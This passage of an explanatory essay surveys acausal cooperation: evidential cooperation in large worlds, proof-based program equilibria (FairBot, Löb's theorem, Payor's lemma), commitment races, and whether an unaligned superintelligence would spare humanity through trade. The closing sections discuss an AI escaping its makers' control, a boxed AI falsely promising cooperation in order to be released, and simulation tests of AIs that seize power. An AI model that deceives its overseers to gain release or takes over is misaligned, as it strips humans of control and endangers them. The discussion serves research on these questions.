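| **Each spends 1.5 units on Bob's goal** | 12 | 3.46 |
| **Each spends 1.85 units on Bob's goal** | 11.3 | 3.85 |
| **Each spends 2.25 units on Bob's goal** | 10.5 | 4.24 |

Alice and Bob both gain in each of the last three rows, but Alice prefers the second and Bob the fourth. The third is approximately the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises Alice's gain multiplied by Bob's. Treutlein thought this solution could serve as a Schelling point because it follows from a few plausible axioms. But other solutions follow from other axioms, and we can only guess whether strangers in another universe would find the same axioms natural.

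### Partners who can't repay

Oesterheld developed Drescher's point that the person one helps needn't be the person who helps in return. He described a long list of players who each either give $5 to the next person on the list or take $2 for themselves. No player knows their own position, and the person who receives a gift has no way to return it. If the players think alike, giving is evidence that the previous player will give too, so a player who gives will probably receive $5, while one who takes will probably get only $2.

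The scheme fails if the players learn their positions. The first player has nobody before her, so she takes the $2. The second player can work this out, so she takes the $2 too, and so does each player after her. Players who had settled on a policy before learning their positions would avoid this, as an updateless agent would.

Oesterheld thought a cooperator could safely exclude only agents who don't cooperate in this way at all. If she adopted a stricter rule, that would be evidence that others were adopting rules that exclude her. A similar problem arises when players exempt themselves from cooperating. A player called Dennis might like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", but the same reasoning would lead a player called Dana to exempt herself instead, so he can't expect others to adopt his version.

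Even this exclusion makes the theory somewhat different from morality, because it leaves out the many philosophers who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as well as young children and animals, who don't reason about such things at all. Oesterheld cared about their welfare anyway, but for other reasons.

### What distant agents might want

Some agents can't take part whatever their decision theory. One of Oesterheld's examples is an alien species that cares only about its own members, whose bodies couldn't exist under our physical laws. People here can do nothing for them. Another is a pair of monarchs in separate universes, each with a hundred tons of steel. The queen wants as many paperclips as possible, and the king wants as many staples. If they are equally good at making both, neither gains by trading, because each ton spent on the other's goal is a ton not spent on their own.

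For everyone else, the difficulty is finding out what they want. Oesterheld suggested starting with human values and asking which of them biological and cultural evolution would also tend to produce on other planets. He was interested only in what people want for places far from their own lives, which may differ from what they want at home. The closest evidence he found was research by Paul Bain and colleagues, who asked people to imagine society in 2050 after changes such as legalising marijuana or limiting climate change. People's support for a policy depended most reliably on whether they thought it would make future people more caring and moral. Their expectations about crime, poverty or economic development mattered less consistently.

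Oesterheld presented these results as an illustration, not a guide to action, and they provide little, if any, evidence about extraterrestrials. He also looked at the values of people who already accepted this kind of reasoning, but they were very few and came largely from the same small communities. Many of the agents who matter most might be AIs, whose values needn't resemble those of any evolved species.

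Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, so that a mind sharing all of them except the dislike of boredom might repeat one excellent experience forever. If other species' values are equally fragile, a rough guess at them could be worthless. Oesterheld replied that a world of repetitive happiness would still be far better than a world of suffering. He added that a cooperator doesn't have to satisfy one particular species. If the values of different species lie close together, a guess that misses one may well suit another. But if they form small clusters with wide gaps between them, most guesses will suit nobody, and he had no way of telling which is true.

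A broader objection is that people will never know enough about anyone else's values to justify serving them. Oesterheld answered that people don't know how common their own values are either. Values vary greatly even on Earth, so nobody has grounds for assuming that hers are the most widespread in the universe. This is a good reason not to give one's own values extra weight in the compromise, but it doesn't make a poor guess about someone else's values useful. A person who knows her own goals in detail will also usually serve them more efficiently than a stranger's.

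### When cooperation pays

Oesterheld expected most of the correlations to be weak but thought the large number of agents would make up for it. If an agent's cooperation is evidence that each of a billion others is 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, it can expect ten million more of them to cooperate. This holds even if many times as many agents ignore the argument.

Whether having more agents lowers the required correlation depends on how many of them each act benefits. In the donation game, a cooperator pays every other player, so with 2,001 players the required correlation falls from 13 percentage points to about an eighth of one point. In another of his models, each agent has a separate goal and can help only a fixed number of others. A larger universe then contains more helpers but also more agents who need help, so its size makes no difference. If each agent can help one other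 and their choices match perfectly, an agent gains by helping whenever the help is worth more to the recipient than what the helper gives up. If the correlation is only 1 percentage point, the help must be worth a hundred times as much.

A large number of agents can therefore make up for weak correlations only if many agents share each goal, so that one act benefits all who share it. But then many of the agents whose choices are correlated with a person's own will also share her goal, and she loses something whenever they cooperate.

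Treutlein's model takes this into account. He first wrote it in 2018 and revised it heavily in 2023. By then, Oesterheld's "multiverse-wide superrationality" had become known as *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL). In one example, each player lives in a separate universe and is equally likely to have either of two sets of values. A selfish act produces 3 units for the player's own values and none for the other set, while a cooperative act produces 2 units for each. If everyone chooses alike, a player can expect the following totals.

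| Number of other players | Everyone cooperates | Everyone is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 22 | 18 |

With only one other player, acting selfishly is better even if their choices match perfectly. By cooperating, the player gives up 1 unit in her own universe. There is a 50% chance that the other player shares her values, in which case she loses another unit, and a 50% chance that she gains 2 units because their values differ. Each additional player therefore adds half a unit on average, so it takes more than two of them to make up for her own sacrifice, which is negligible when there are billions of players.

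Treutlein also asked whether such cooperation could be an equilibrium. In a *Nash equilibrium*, the usual concept in game theory, no player can do better by changing only their own choice. When players in separate universes can't affect one another and value what happens in each universe independently, the only Nash equilibrium is for each player to serve their own values in their own universe. Treutlein therefore used *dependency equilibria*, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had introduced. In a dependency equilibrium, the players share beliefs about how their choices are correlated, and each makes the choice with the best expected result given what it implies about the others' choices.

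Cooperation can be an equilibrium of this kind. Treutlein proved that any definite plan can be one if it leaves every player at least as well off as the selfish outcome. In the proof, each player believes that the others will follow the plan if she does and act selfishly if she doesn't. Cooperating is therefore consistent with rational choice under EDT, but the proof gives no reason to think that real agents have such beliefs. The selfish outcome is also a dependency equilibrium, and it is the only kind possible if the players believe that their choices are independent.

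A compromise between everyone might also break up because a smaller group could do better by cooperating only among themselves. Dai and Nesov had discussed the same danger in 2009. Treutlein showed that the Nash bargaining solution is sometimes unstable for this reason. Some stable compromise always exists if a group that leaves expects the remaining players to choose whichever of their efficient plans is worst for the group. If the group instead expects them to go back to serving their own values, there may be no stable compromise.

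### Near-copies and other minds

Oesterheld himself raised the objection that a person's choices may be correlated only with those of near-copies, who would mostly share her values and so have nothing to trade. Treutlein's example can show how much this matters. Suppose that if she cooperates, players with the same values are more likely to cooperate by *d*, and players with different values by *e*. Each other player then adds *e* − *d*/2 on average to her expected payoff from cooperating. In a very large universe, cooperating benefits her if *e* is more than half of *d*, even if both are tiny. For example, if *d* is 1 percentage point, she benefits if *e* is 0.8 points but not if it is 0.4. If her choices are correlated only with those of near-copies, *e* is zero and cooperating makes her worse off.

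Oesterheld replied that minds with all kinds of goals can follow the same decision theory. Yudkowsky and Tomasik, for example, agree that decisions should take into account more than cause and effect, but their values differ considerably. He conceded that it is difficult to draw firm conclusions without an accepted theory of how decisions correlate. His reply makes it unlikely that *e* is exactly zero, but two agents can share a decision theory and still respond differently to an argument as unusual as this one. The case for cooperating depends on the ratio of the two numbers, and nobody has measured either of them.

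Treutlein observed that someone who doubts the link with agents of other values can represent that doubt by acting as if there were fewer of them. This can shrink the gains sharply. Suppose two sets of values both have square-root returns to resources. If each side thinks half of the other agents hold the opposite values, the best compromise leaves both about 41 per cent better off. If each thinks the share is a quarter, the gain is about 5 per cent, and at a tenth it is 0.6 per cent. Each side expects fewer partners and less from each of them, which Armstrong called a "double decrease". The gains fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, as they do with logarithmic values.

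Some of the agents might also do the opposite of what similar agents do. Oesterheld thought this would be rare, since learning that one agent has cooperated should normally raise one's estimate of how many others do. Nor can every agent do the opposite of every other, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree.

None of this gives a causal decision theorist a reason to take part, but Oesterheld saw two ways to involve her. One depends on the many-worlds interpretation. If it is true, near-copies of her constantly come into existence in new branches, and she can influence them before they separate by committing now to cooperate with them later. This covers only branches that split off after her commitment, so it leaves out the distant civilisations that the paper is mainly about.

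She might also be unsure that her theory is right. If she gives EDT even a small chance of being correct, that chance could outweigh everything else because so many agents' choices would then be linked to hers. This looks like basing decisions on a tiny probability of an enormous prize. Oesterheld answered a similar worry about weak correlations by comparing them to drawing balls from a box. If each of a million balls has an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue, some are almost certainly blue. The comparison works for the chance that any particular agent responds, but not for the chance that EDT is correct, because if EDT is wrong, it is wrong for all the agents at once.

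### Recommendations and tests

Oesterheld's practical advice was mostly mild. He said people should avoid harming other value systems for small gains, look for projects that many value systems would welcome, and stop spending money on campaigns that only cancel out their opponents'. He also favoured encouraging moral reflection and ordinary cooperation. Much of this is good advice even if there is no multiverse.

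His most distinctive recommendation was to make sure that future AIs reason correctly about decisions. Such an AI could judge for itself whether distant partners exist and what they want, and could stop cooperating if it found none. Humans would then not have to guess what aliens value. The goals people gave the AI would still matter, because those goals would be part of the compromise.

A 2024 introduction, *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, describes ECL as a potentially crucial consideration, since people might do more good this way than by considering only the causal effects of their actions. The Center on Long-Term Risk hosted much of the research, but according to its *Overview*, ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

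Experiments can't show that superrational choice is correct, because if someone cooperates with her exact copy and does well, a causal theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that she should have defected. But they can show whether anyone reasons superrationally. Oesterheld cites a study by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who sometimes told players of a prisoner's dilemma what the other player had chosen. Players defected 97 per cent of the time when they knew the other had defected and 84 per cent of the time when they knew the other had cooperated, but only 63 per cent of the time when they didn't know. This is what one would expect if some people treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's, and stop doing so once they know what the other player chose. The usual explanation is that the players were irrational, and Oesterheld himself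 doubted that people have strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life.

In 2024 he and four colleagues published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, which they used to test language models. Causal and evidential decision theorists agree on the answers to some of the questions, which test whether a model understands the problem. Other questions ask for a choice on which the two camps disagree. Models varied widely in which theory they favoured, and those that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to lean towards EDT. Among philosophers, by contrast, specialists in decision theory are more likely than their colleagues to take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends. The tests recorded only how models answered questions, so they do not show whether a model that chooses one box would give anything up for a stranger in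 another universe.

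## Proofs of cooperation and the idea of acausal bargaining

Oesterheld avoided mutual prediction by relying on similarity between the agents. Other writers kept mutual prediction but based it on proof instead of guesswork, modeling the agents as computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

### Programs that read each other's code

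Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two charitable funds, each with $10,000 left to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent cleaning up its own town at 3 units and a dollar spent cleaning up the other's town at nothing. If both spend their money at home, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. The funds want different things, as traders do, but they face a prisoner's dilemma.

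If an AI manages each fund and can read the other AI's program before deciding, the people behind the funds are playing a different game, in which each chooses a program. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a set of programs where no player could do better by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative equilibrium predates the name. The economist Preston McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate, and if one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects. But one extra comment in either copy would make both defect. The two funds' AIs would also fail the test, because their code would probably differ to reflect their different causes.

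LessWrong users reached similar ideas on their own. *Reformalizing PD*, a 2009 post, proposed that programs share only an opening passage, which makes them cooperate with any program that begins the same way. The rest of each program can deal with other opponents in any way. cousin_it, who wrote the post, originally predicted that everyone would adopt the passage because it had no downside, but withdrew the prediction after a reader pointed out that a program with the passage can no longer cheat other programs that have it. He later came across the academic papers by accident, after he and the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire had both searched for such work and missed it.

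Matching text is still popular. Daniel Filan, the interviewer in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), recalled a tournament in which many programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a string that, on its own, meant "I will cooperate with you". He doubted that this quite made sense, but thought such tricks could be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation.

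A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does. If both programs try this, each runs a copy of the other, which runs a copy of the first, and neither finishes. Oesterheld published a simple remedy in 2019. His program cooperates without running its opponent 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations is a hundred programs long on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it. An opponent that always defects can exploit the program only 1 per cent of the time.

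### Löb's theorem

Programs can also reason about each other without running each other. *AI cooperation in practice*, which cousin_it posted in 2010, starts with a puzzle about a single program that searches all proofs up to some enormous length for a proof that it returns 1. If it finds such a proof, it returns 1, and otherwise it returns 0. Both answers look consistent, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that the program returns 1.

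Let □*x* mean that *x* has a proof in some fixed system, such as Peano arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove □*x* → *x* ("if *x* has a proof, then *x* is true"), it can also prove *x*. The system can therefore prove □*x* → *x* only for statements that it can already prove, although one might expect it to do so for every *x*.

The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a proof, then *x*". Suppose L has a proof. The system can then prove that L has a proof, and by combining this with L it can prove *x*. We assumed that *x* is true if it has a proof, so *x* is true. This shows that if L has a proof, then *x*, which is equivalent to L. The argument is therefore itself a proof of L, so *x* follows.

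In the puzzle, *x* is "the program returns 1". Anyone who reads the code can see that the program will return 1 if there is a short enough proof that it will. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists if the length limit is high enough, and the program finds it.

Cousin_it was mainly interested in two programs with different code, such as an AI built by humans and one built by aliens. His argument for their cooperation was tentative, since he had been studying the relevant logic for only four days, but readers checked it. *Loebian cooperation, version 2*, from May 2012, restated the problem as a contest between two players who each write a program. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) developed a fuller theory, which they had begun at a workshop in April 2013. They credit the central proof to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, who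 posts as cousin_it.

Their main example, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Suppose two FairBots meet. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

1. From the two programs' code, □B → A and □A → B.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part. So if "A and B" has a proof, both programs cooperate, which means that □(A and B) → (A and B).
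3. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof. Each program finds it and cooperates.

This avoids the endless chain of simulations because neither program has to run the other. A proof is a finite text, and a single proof can cover both programs.

The outcome depends on the programs' default. If two programs instead defect when they find a proof that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperate, the same three steps prove that both defect. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't lead to cooperation by itself. FairBots cooperate because they are designed to look for a proof of cooperation.

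A FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements. It also cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages, and with some that use a different proof system. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the derivation for AI agents that choose their policies by reading one another's, and confirms that two FairBots are in equilibrium. If one player switches to a program that defects, the other's FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too.

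FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would do better to defect. Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting such programs with the example of someone who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated and put her in hospital, but that was never likely, whatever she did, so she doesn't owe it to the virus to infect her friends in return.

Their PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof needs a stronger proof system. A FairBot defects only if it finds no proof of cooperation, and showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

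| Program | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent always defects | Opponent is an exact copy | Opponent is the same program, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text matcher** | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **PrudentBot** | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

PrudentBot also cooperates with FairBot, but no program is best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes a given program for any feature of its code. TrollBot, one of the paper's examples, cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with a constant defector. The authors thought such opponents unlikely to arise naturally but had no formal argument for ignoring them.

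### Agents with limited resources

Proofs of this kind may be far too long to find by brute force. In the 2010 thread, cousin_it guessed that his two programs would need a proof of about 10,000 symbols, which would mean trying about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Another participant estimated that a blind search could reach a length of about 50 on a home computer, 100 with a worldwide computing effort and 500 on a computer the size of the universe. A program could try promising proofs first, but against an opponent that always defects, it would still have to finish the search before giving up.

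Critch (2016) addressed the theoretical side of this problem with a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and speed. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the work in 2019. Critch's FairBot looks only for proofs of up to *k* characters. He proved that two of these FairBots cooperate whenever *k* is large enough, although people tend to guess that they will defect because each would have to prove something about a search as long as its own and would exceed the limit.

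The guess is wrong because a proof about a search can be much shorter than the search. A limit of a million characters takes only seven digits to write, and a limit of a billion takes ten. As *k* grows, the space allowed for a proof grows much faster than the proof the programs need, so the proof eventually fits.

The result also applies to programs written by different people, as long as each program cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the other will. This makes the approach much more robust than a test for identical text. The result shows that agents with limited computing power can cooperate this way in principle, but a search that is guaranteed to succeed may still take far too long to be practical.

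### Payor's lemma

Critch later adopted a simpler argument that uses a lemma by James Payor and doesn't need the self-referring sentence L. According to the lemma, if the system can prove □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, it can prove *x*.

To apply this to two agents, let *x* mean "both cooperate". In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (March 2023), Critch interprets □*x* → *x* as a kind of trustworthiness, meaning that if the agents verify that they will both cooperate, then they do. Suppose each agent cooperates once it has verified that the pair is trustworthy in this sense. Then both cooperate if □(□*x* → *x*), so the lemma's assumption holds. The lemma's proof takes six lines.

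| Line | Formula | Why it holds | Meaning for the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* → (□*x* → *x*) | If *x* is true, "if anything, then *x*" is true as well | If both cooperate, the pair is trustworthy |
| 2 | □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*) | Line 1 has a proof, so any proof of *x* extends to a proof of □*x* → *x* | If they verifiably cooperate, they are verifiably trustworthy |
| 3 | □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* | This is the assumption | If they are verifiably trustworthy, both cooperate |
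| 4 | □*x* → *x* | Lines 2 and 3 together | The pair is trustworthy |
| 5 | □(□*x* → *x*) | Line 4 now has a proof | The pair is verifiably trustworthy |
| 6 | *x* | Lines 3 and 5 together | Both cooperate |

The reasoning is not circular, because line 4 shows only that a proof of cooperation would be reliable, without assuming that anyone cooperates. Given this result, the agents' rules lead them to cooperate.

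In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (February 2023), Critch stated the result for three agents, each of which checks that the group is trustworthy before cooperating. Three agents could also cooperate by each looking for a proof that the other two will cooperate, but then A has to reason about B's reasoning about C, and the proof is longer. Critch counted about six lines of logic for his method and about eighteen for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

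*Comparing Payor & Löb* (November 2025) tries to explain the difference between Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma by calling □*x* belief, □*x* → *x* reliability, and □(□*x* → *x*) trust. In these terms, Löb's theorem derives belief in *x* from trust in *x*, while Payor's lemma derives it from a proof that trust in *x* implies *x*.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (March 2026) used the lemma to define what looked like a new version of FairBot. This version cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate if there is a proof that FairBot will. The post checked the results by tracing what each player imagines the other imagining. The new definition needed two levels of this instead of the old one's four, and the author thought two felt closer to how people reason about such problems.

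In July, however, the author reported in a follow-up that the new program was just the original FairBot. The two definitions are logically equivalent, so Payor's approach makes the same cooperation easier to prove but doesn't produce a better partner. The author had also tried to design a PrudentBot this way, but still had to assume consistency, which had complicated the original PrudentBot.

### Acausal normalcy

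In March 2023 Critch applied these results to civilisations that can never meet. In the usual account, a civilisation simulates another that is simulating it, and the two negotiate through the nested simulations. Critch thought they would do better to write arguments about each other, since an argument like Payor's can refer to itself and still be only a few lines long.

He also thought that pairwise trade mattered less than an "acausal economy" in which many civilisations reward whatever they all value. Beyond this economy, he described an acausal society whose members could agree on norms and refuse certain kinds of trade, as countries do through embargoes.

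Critch compared the search for such norms to moral philosophy. Someone considers whether beings who reflected on a norm would support it, and supports it if they would. He argued that this reasoning, though it seems circular, can reach a conclusion in the same way as Payor's proof. He called the result *acausal normalcy* because he expected many of the norms to be familiar.

His main candidates concern boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. On Earth, one such norm is that people should get someone's consent before entering their home. The cosmic equivalent is that civilisations should get one another's consent before visiting, or before filling a region with copies of themselves. Critch thought very different beings could easily settle on such norms, because boundaries are physical facts they can all notice.

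Critch wrote partly to reassure readers, and believed that the distress some people felt came from a fixation on worst-case bargains like the one in Roko's post. His conclusion that no powerful hazard survives careful reasoning is an informed judgement, but the theorems don't establish it. They show that agents with suitable code can cooperate without contact, and leave open whether other agents could make credible threats by similar means. He did not offer the norms as a substitute for AI safety, and he strongly suspected that AIs would not automatically discover and obey them.

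One reader asked why the result would be a set of norms, when each civilisation could work out its values and merge them with everyone else's into a single utility function. The reader added that much of the acausal economy might consist of AIs that had escaped their makers' control. Critch replied that merging values is risky and itself needs rules. The parties have to decide, for example, whether to add or multiply their utilities, and how to treat a partner that has exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share.

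A later reviewer of the essay agreed that abstract reasoning was a better model than simulation, and that it made sense to think about the economy as a whole. But the reviewer doubted that human moral philosophy was a good guide to what most civilisations want, since most of them could, for example, hate logarithmic spirals and have a norm against them. The reviewer added that very powerful civilisations might have little need of others' goodwill, and that humanity might already count as a defector because of how it treats animals.

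The argument leaves out how a population would choose *x*. Payor's lemma works for any *x*, so it would let a population settle on a ban on spirals as easily as on a rule about consent, provided that its members already had the same *x* in mind.

### Many fair-looking splits

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious goal, but most trades have many possible terms. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) recounts Tennenholtz's proof of what game theorists call a folk theorem. Roughly, programs that read each other can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player at least what they could secure against hostile opponents. Many outcomes can meet that condition, so the players still have to settle on one. Proof-based agents have the same difficulty. According to Barasz and colleagues, programs like FairBot turn other games into bargaining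 problems but don't solve those problems.

In the case of Alice's coin, suppose again that humans value a share of the universe at its square root. Any deal that gives them between 25 and 50 per cent then benefits both sides, but several reasonable-looking rules lead to different deals.

| Rule for choosing the deal | Humans' share | Humans' average | Maximiser's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No deal** | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
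| **Make the sum of the averages as large as possible** | 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **Make the product of the gains as large as possible (Nash)** | 36.9% | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| **Give both sides the same gain** | 38.2% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| **Use cousin_it's round numbers** | 40% | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Suppose the friendly AI will accept only equal gains and the maximiser will accept only the Nash solution. They disagree over little more than 1 per cent of the universe, but neither can prove that the other will carry out its preferred deal, so neither gains from trade. If they could talk, they would presumably settle the difference quickly.

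Conitzer and Oesterheld see the same danger among AIs on Earth. Each AI might follow an equilibrium that is slightly better for itself, and the combination might be neither an equilibrium nor a good result. They note that in experiments, standard learning algorithms have tended to end up defecting against each other, even where cooperative equilibria exist. With three or more parties, it is also unclear who will side with whom. Barasz and colleagues found it harder to imagine three agents dividing a prize by majority agreement than two cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, even if all three can read each other's code.

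A participant in a March 2026 LessWrong discussion suggested separating the agreement from the pursuit of each party's goals. The parties would first sign a contract, which would be a computation that they all allow to influence them. The computation would then determine what each should do, based on who had signed. The signatories might not have to predict every detail of the deal, but they would still have to choose the same contract.

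### The race to commit

An agent willing to accept any deal that leaves it better off can expect to be offered barely more than its minimum. If the friendly AI will accept anything above 25 per cent, the maximiser does best by offering 26 per cent and refusing to go higher. If the maximiser is the one willing to accept any beneficial deal, the friendly AI should insist on 49 per cent. Each side therefore gains by committing to a demand before the other does. But if the friendly AI commits to taking at least 45 per cent and the maximiser commits to giving no more than 30 per cent, there is no deal.

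Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, called this a *commitment race* in 2019. Agents with no contact can race, even though neither sees when the other commits, because the outcome depends on which of them treats the other's demand as fixed. An agent that predicts exactly what its partner will do may find that the partner has committed to a harsh demand, and that its own best reply is to give in. It would have done better to commit before predicting. The human who wrote down $9 against a superintelligence in the $10 game exploited this disadvantage.

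The incentive is perverse because it rewards agents for deciding before they have thought carefully about whom they are dealing with. One possible remedy is updateless decision theory, which lets an agent choose its policy as though it had not yet learned of its partner's demand. But if both agents do this, each is choosing a policy in light of the other's, and the theory doesn't determine which should adapt.

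Yudkowsky's idea of sometimes refusing unfair offers greatly reduces the damage from small disagreements about fairness. Suppose the friendly AI considers equal gains fair and the maximiser offers the Nash solution. The friendly AI can accept with a probability just under 90 per cent, which leaves the maximiser slightly worse off on average than if it had offered equal gains. The two then lose only a little to their disagreement. If the maximiser offered 26 per cent, the friendly AI would accept only about half the time. The policy works only if the maximiser can predict it and the two sides' ideas of fairness are fairly close to begin with.

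### Programs that nobody can read

All the theorems assume that each program can read the other's code. In 2009, readers of *Reformalizing PD* objected that somebody must also guarantee that the other player will really run that code. One suggested that AIs could send probes to inspect each other's software at random, but another replied that parts that look innocent separately can together form a hidden back door. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that a perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results mean that rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas.

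The assumption is easier to meet for some AIs on Earth than for two civilisations that can never exchange a signal and so can't show each other their programs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* suggests that the prompts people give to language models could count as programs in such a game, and the models could show one another their prompts.

They could still imagine a possible alien program, write it down and, in principle, prove how it would respond to their own. But the proof wouldn't show whether anyone runs that program. In the example of T and S, whose worlds suit different goods, T should trade only if the chance that a partner exists and reciprocates is above 10 per cent. If T can prove that a certain program would reciprocate, but thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that S runs it or anything like it, the proof isn't enough to justify the trade.

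The partner also has to have thought of T. A critic in the March 2026 discussion complained that most accounts of acausal trade start with two agents that already have detailed models of each other. The critic argued that there are really far more possible partners than atoms in the visible universe, too many for even a superintelligence to work out what each would do. Critch's focus on widely shared norms partly answers this, since a civilisation would need to know which norms are common among its possible partners rather than identify particular ones. Which norms are common depends on what civilisations actually exist, not on logic.

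Agents that can only guess at each other's reasoning would also need to cooperate on the basis of probabilities. LessWrong's wiki article *Payor's Lemma* says the lemma may have a probabilistic version, unlike Löb's theorem, which could allow agents to cooperate despite this uncertainty. The agents would still need a source for their probabilities, and no one has observed any member of the population they would be estimating.

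## Would a hostile AI spare humans for the sake of trade? The dispute since 2017

Nesov suggested in 2009 that a paperclip maximiser might restore humanity as its side of a trade with the friendly AI that people could have built instead. If he was right, losing control of a superintelligent AI might not mean extinction. But the two AIs would be in different branches and would have to make and keep the bargain without contact.

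In his 2017 sequence on acausal trade, Stuart Armstrong examined what could prevent such bargains. He had expected subtle theoretical obstacles, but concluded that most were practical. Agents may be so unusual that none can work out who else exists. Their goals may be incompatible, they may disagree about decision theory or fairness, and their makers may have deliberately built them not to trade. Each obstacle shrinks the network of traders, and the remaining members then give less because they have less to gain. If each member's contribution is proportional to the number of members, halving the network cuts total contributions to a quarter. An enormous number of potential traders might make up for this, but Armstrong warned that a trader can only imagine its partners, so its biases can distort its picture of them.

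One theoretical problem was whether a deal could bind agents before they exist. If every possible agent joined such a deal, they would all maximise one joint utility function, much as Dai had imagined. Armstrong asked why an agent would accept a deal that gives it nothing at the moment it accepts, and how all the agents could start from the same probabilities. Armstrong's first question applies to Nesov's maximiser, which already controls the planet by the time it works out what it might have agreed to.

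Armstrong called a trade "fully" acausal if the agents' futures never meet. This is true of AIs in different Everett branches, so neither can reward or punish the other directly.

### Soares on generosity

In 2022 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, responded to a tweet in which Will Eden suggested that a paperclip maximiser might leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds. Soares thought Eden had misunderstood the theory. An agent that follows it takes one box in Newcomb's problem, or cooperates with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma, only because it gets more of what it wants that way. The agent takes both boxes if the predictor fills the opaque box regardless of what the agent will do, and it defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

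Soares thought that people dealing with a superintelligence would be much like the rock. Suppose they have an AI locked in a box and want half the universe in return for releasing it. They study the AI, decide there is a 50 per cent chance that it will keep its word, and release it because a quarter of the universe on average is better than their other prospects. An AI that intended to cheat would have looked the same to them, so they would have released it too, and it would end up with twice as many paperclips as if it had kept its word. The AI has a reason to keep its word only if their decision to trust it depends on what it will actually do, perhaps millions of years later. He suspected that anyone who understood an AI that well could build a friendly one instead.

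An AI is more likely to give people what they ask for if they ask for less, but Soares doubted that this would be enough. He put one star system at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources an AI from Earth could reach. Giving people a star is therefore worthwhile only if there is more than a 10⁻²⁴ chance that they would have kept the AI locked up had it been going to cheat. Soares thought that a superintelligence could study human brains closely enough to conclude that the chance was even smaller that anyone had looked in the right place to tell whether it would cheat.

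This is a strong argument against relying on a bargain with an AI that one is about to release. Nesov's trade is different, because a friendly AI in another branch makes the predictions and provides the compensation. When a reader raised this possibility, Soares objected that branches where humanity survives might be extremely rare, that the survivors might not know which of many possible AIs to compensate, and that they might prefer to use their resources for something else.

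### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, answered with a concrete offer. If humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and settles much of the universe, it should simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI and test any simulated AI that takes over. To pass, the AI must let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years and rewrite itself so that it will never harm them. It must do this before it is smart enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. An AI that passes gets ten real planets, and one that fails gets at most a server to run on.

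The plan descends from Nelson's, but the reward is outside the simulation, so it can appeal to an AI that doesn't value simulated paperclips. Matolcsi also wanted to avoid threats, and thought that even an AI that failed should end up glad to have been created. A real AI that accepts the offer gives up the Earth but can still take the rest of the universe.

The simulations were the least popular part of the argument. Lucius Bushnaq warned, much as Nelson had in 2007, that a victorious AI could run simulations of its own. He thought humanity's share should depend on its chance of winning, however many simulations anyone ran. Soares agreed that the number of simulations was irrelevant. For an AI that maximises the number of paperclips everywhere, a million simulations that each give it ten planets are worth the same as one that gives it ten million. Matolcsi accepted this for such an AI, but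 he thought the first AI to take over might reason more like a causal decision theorist, in which case it would want to know how likely it was to be in a simulation.

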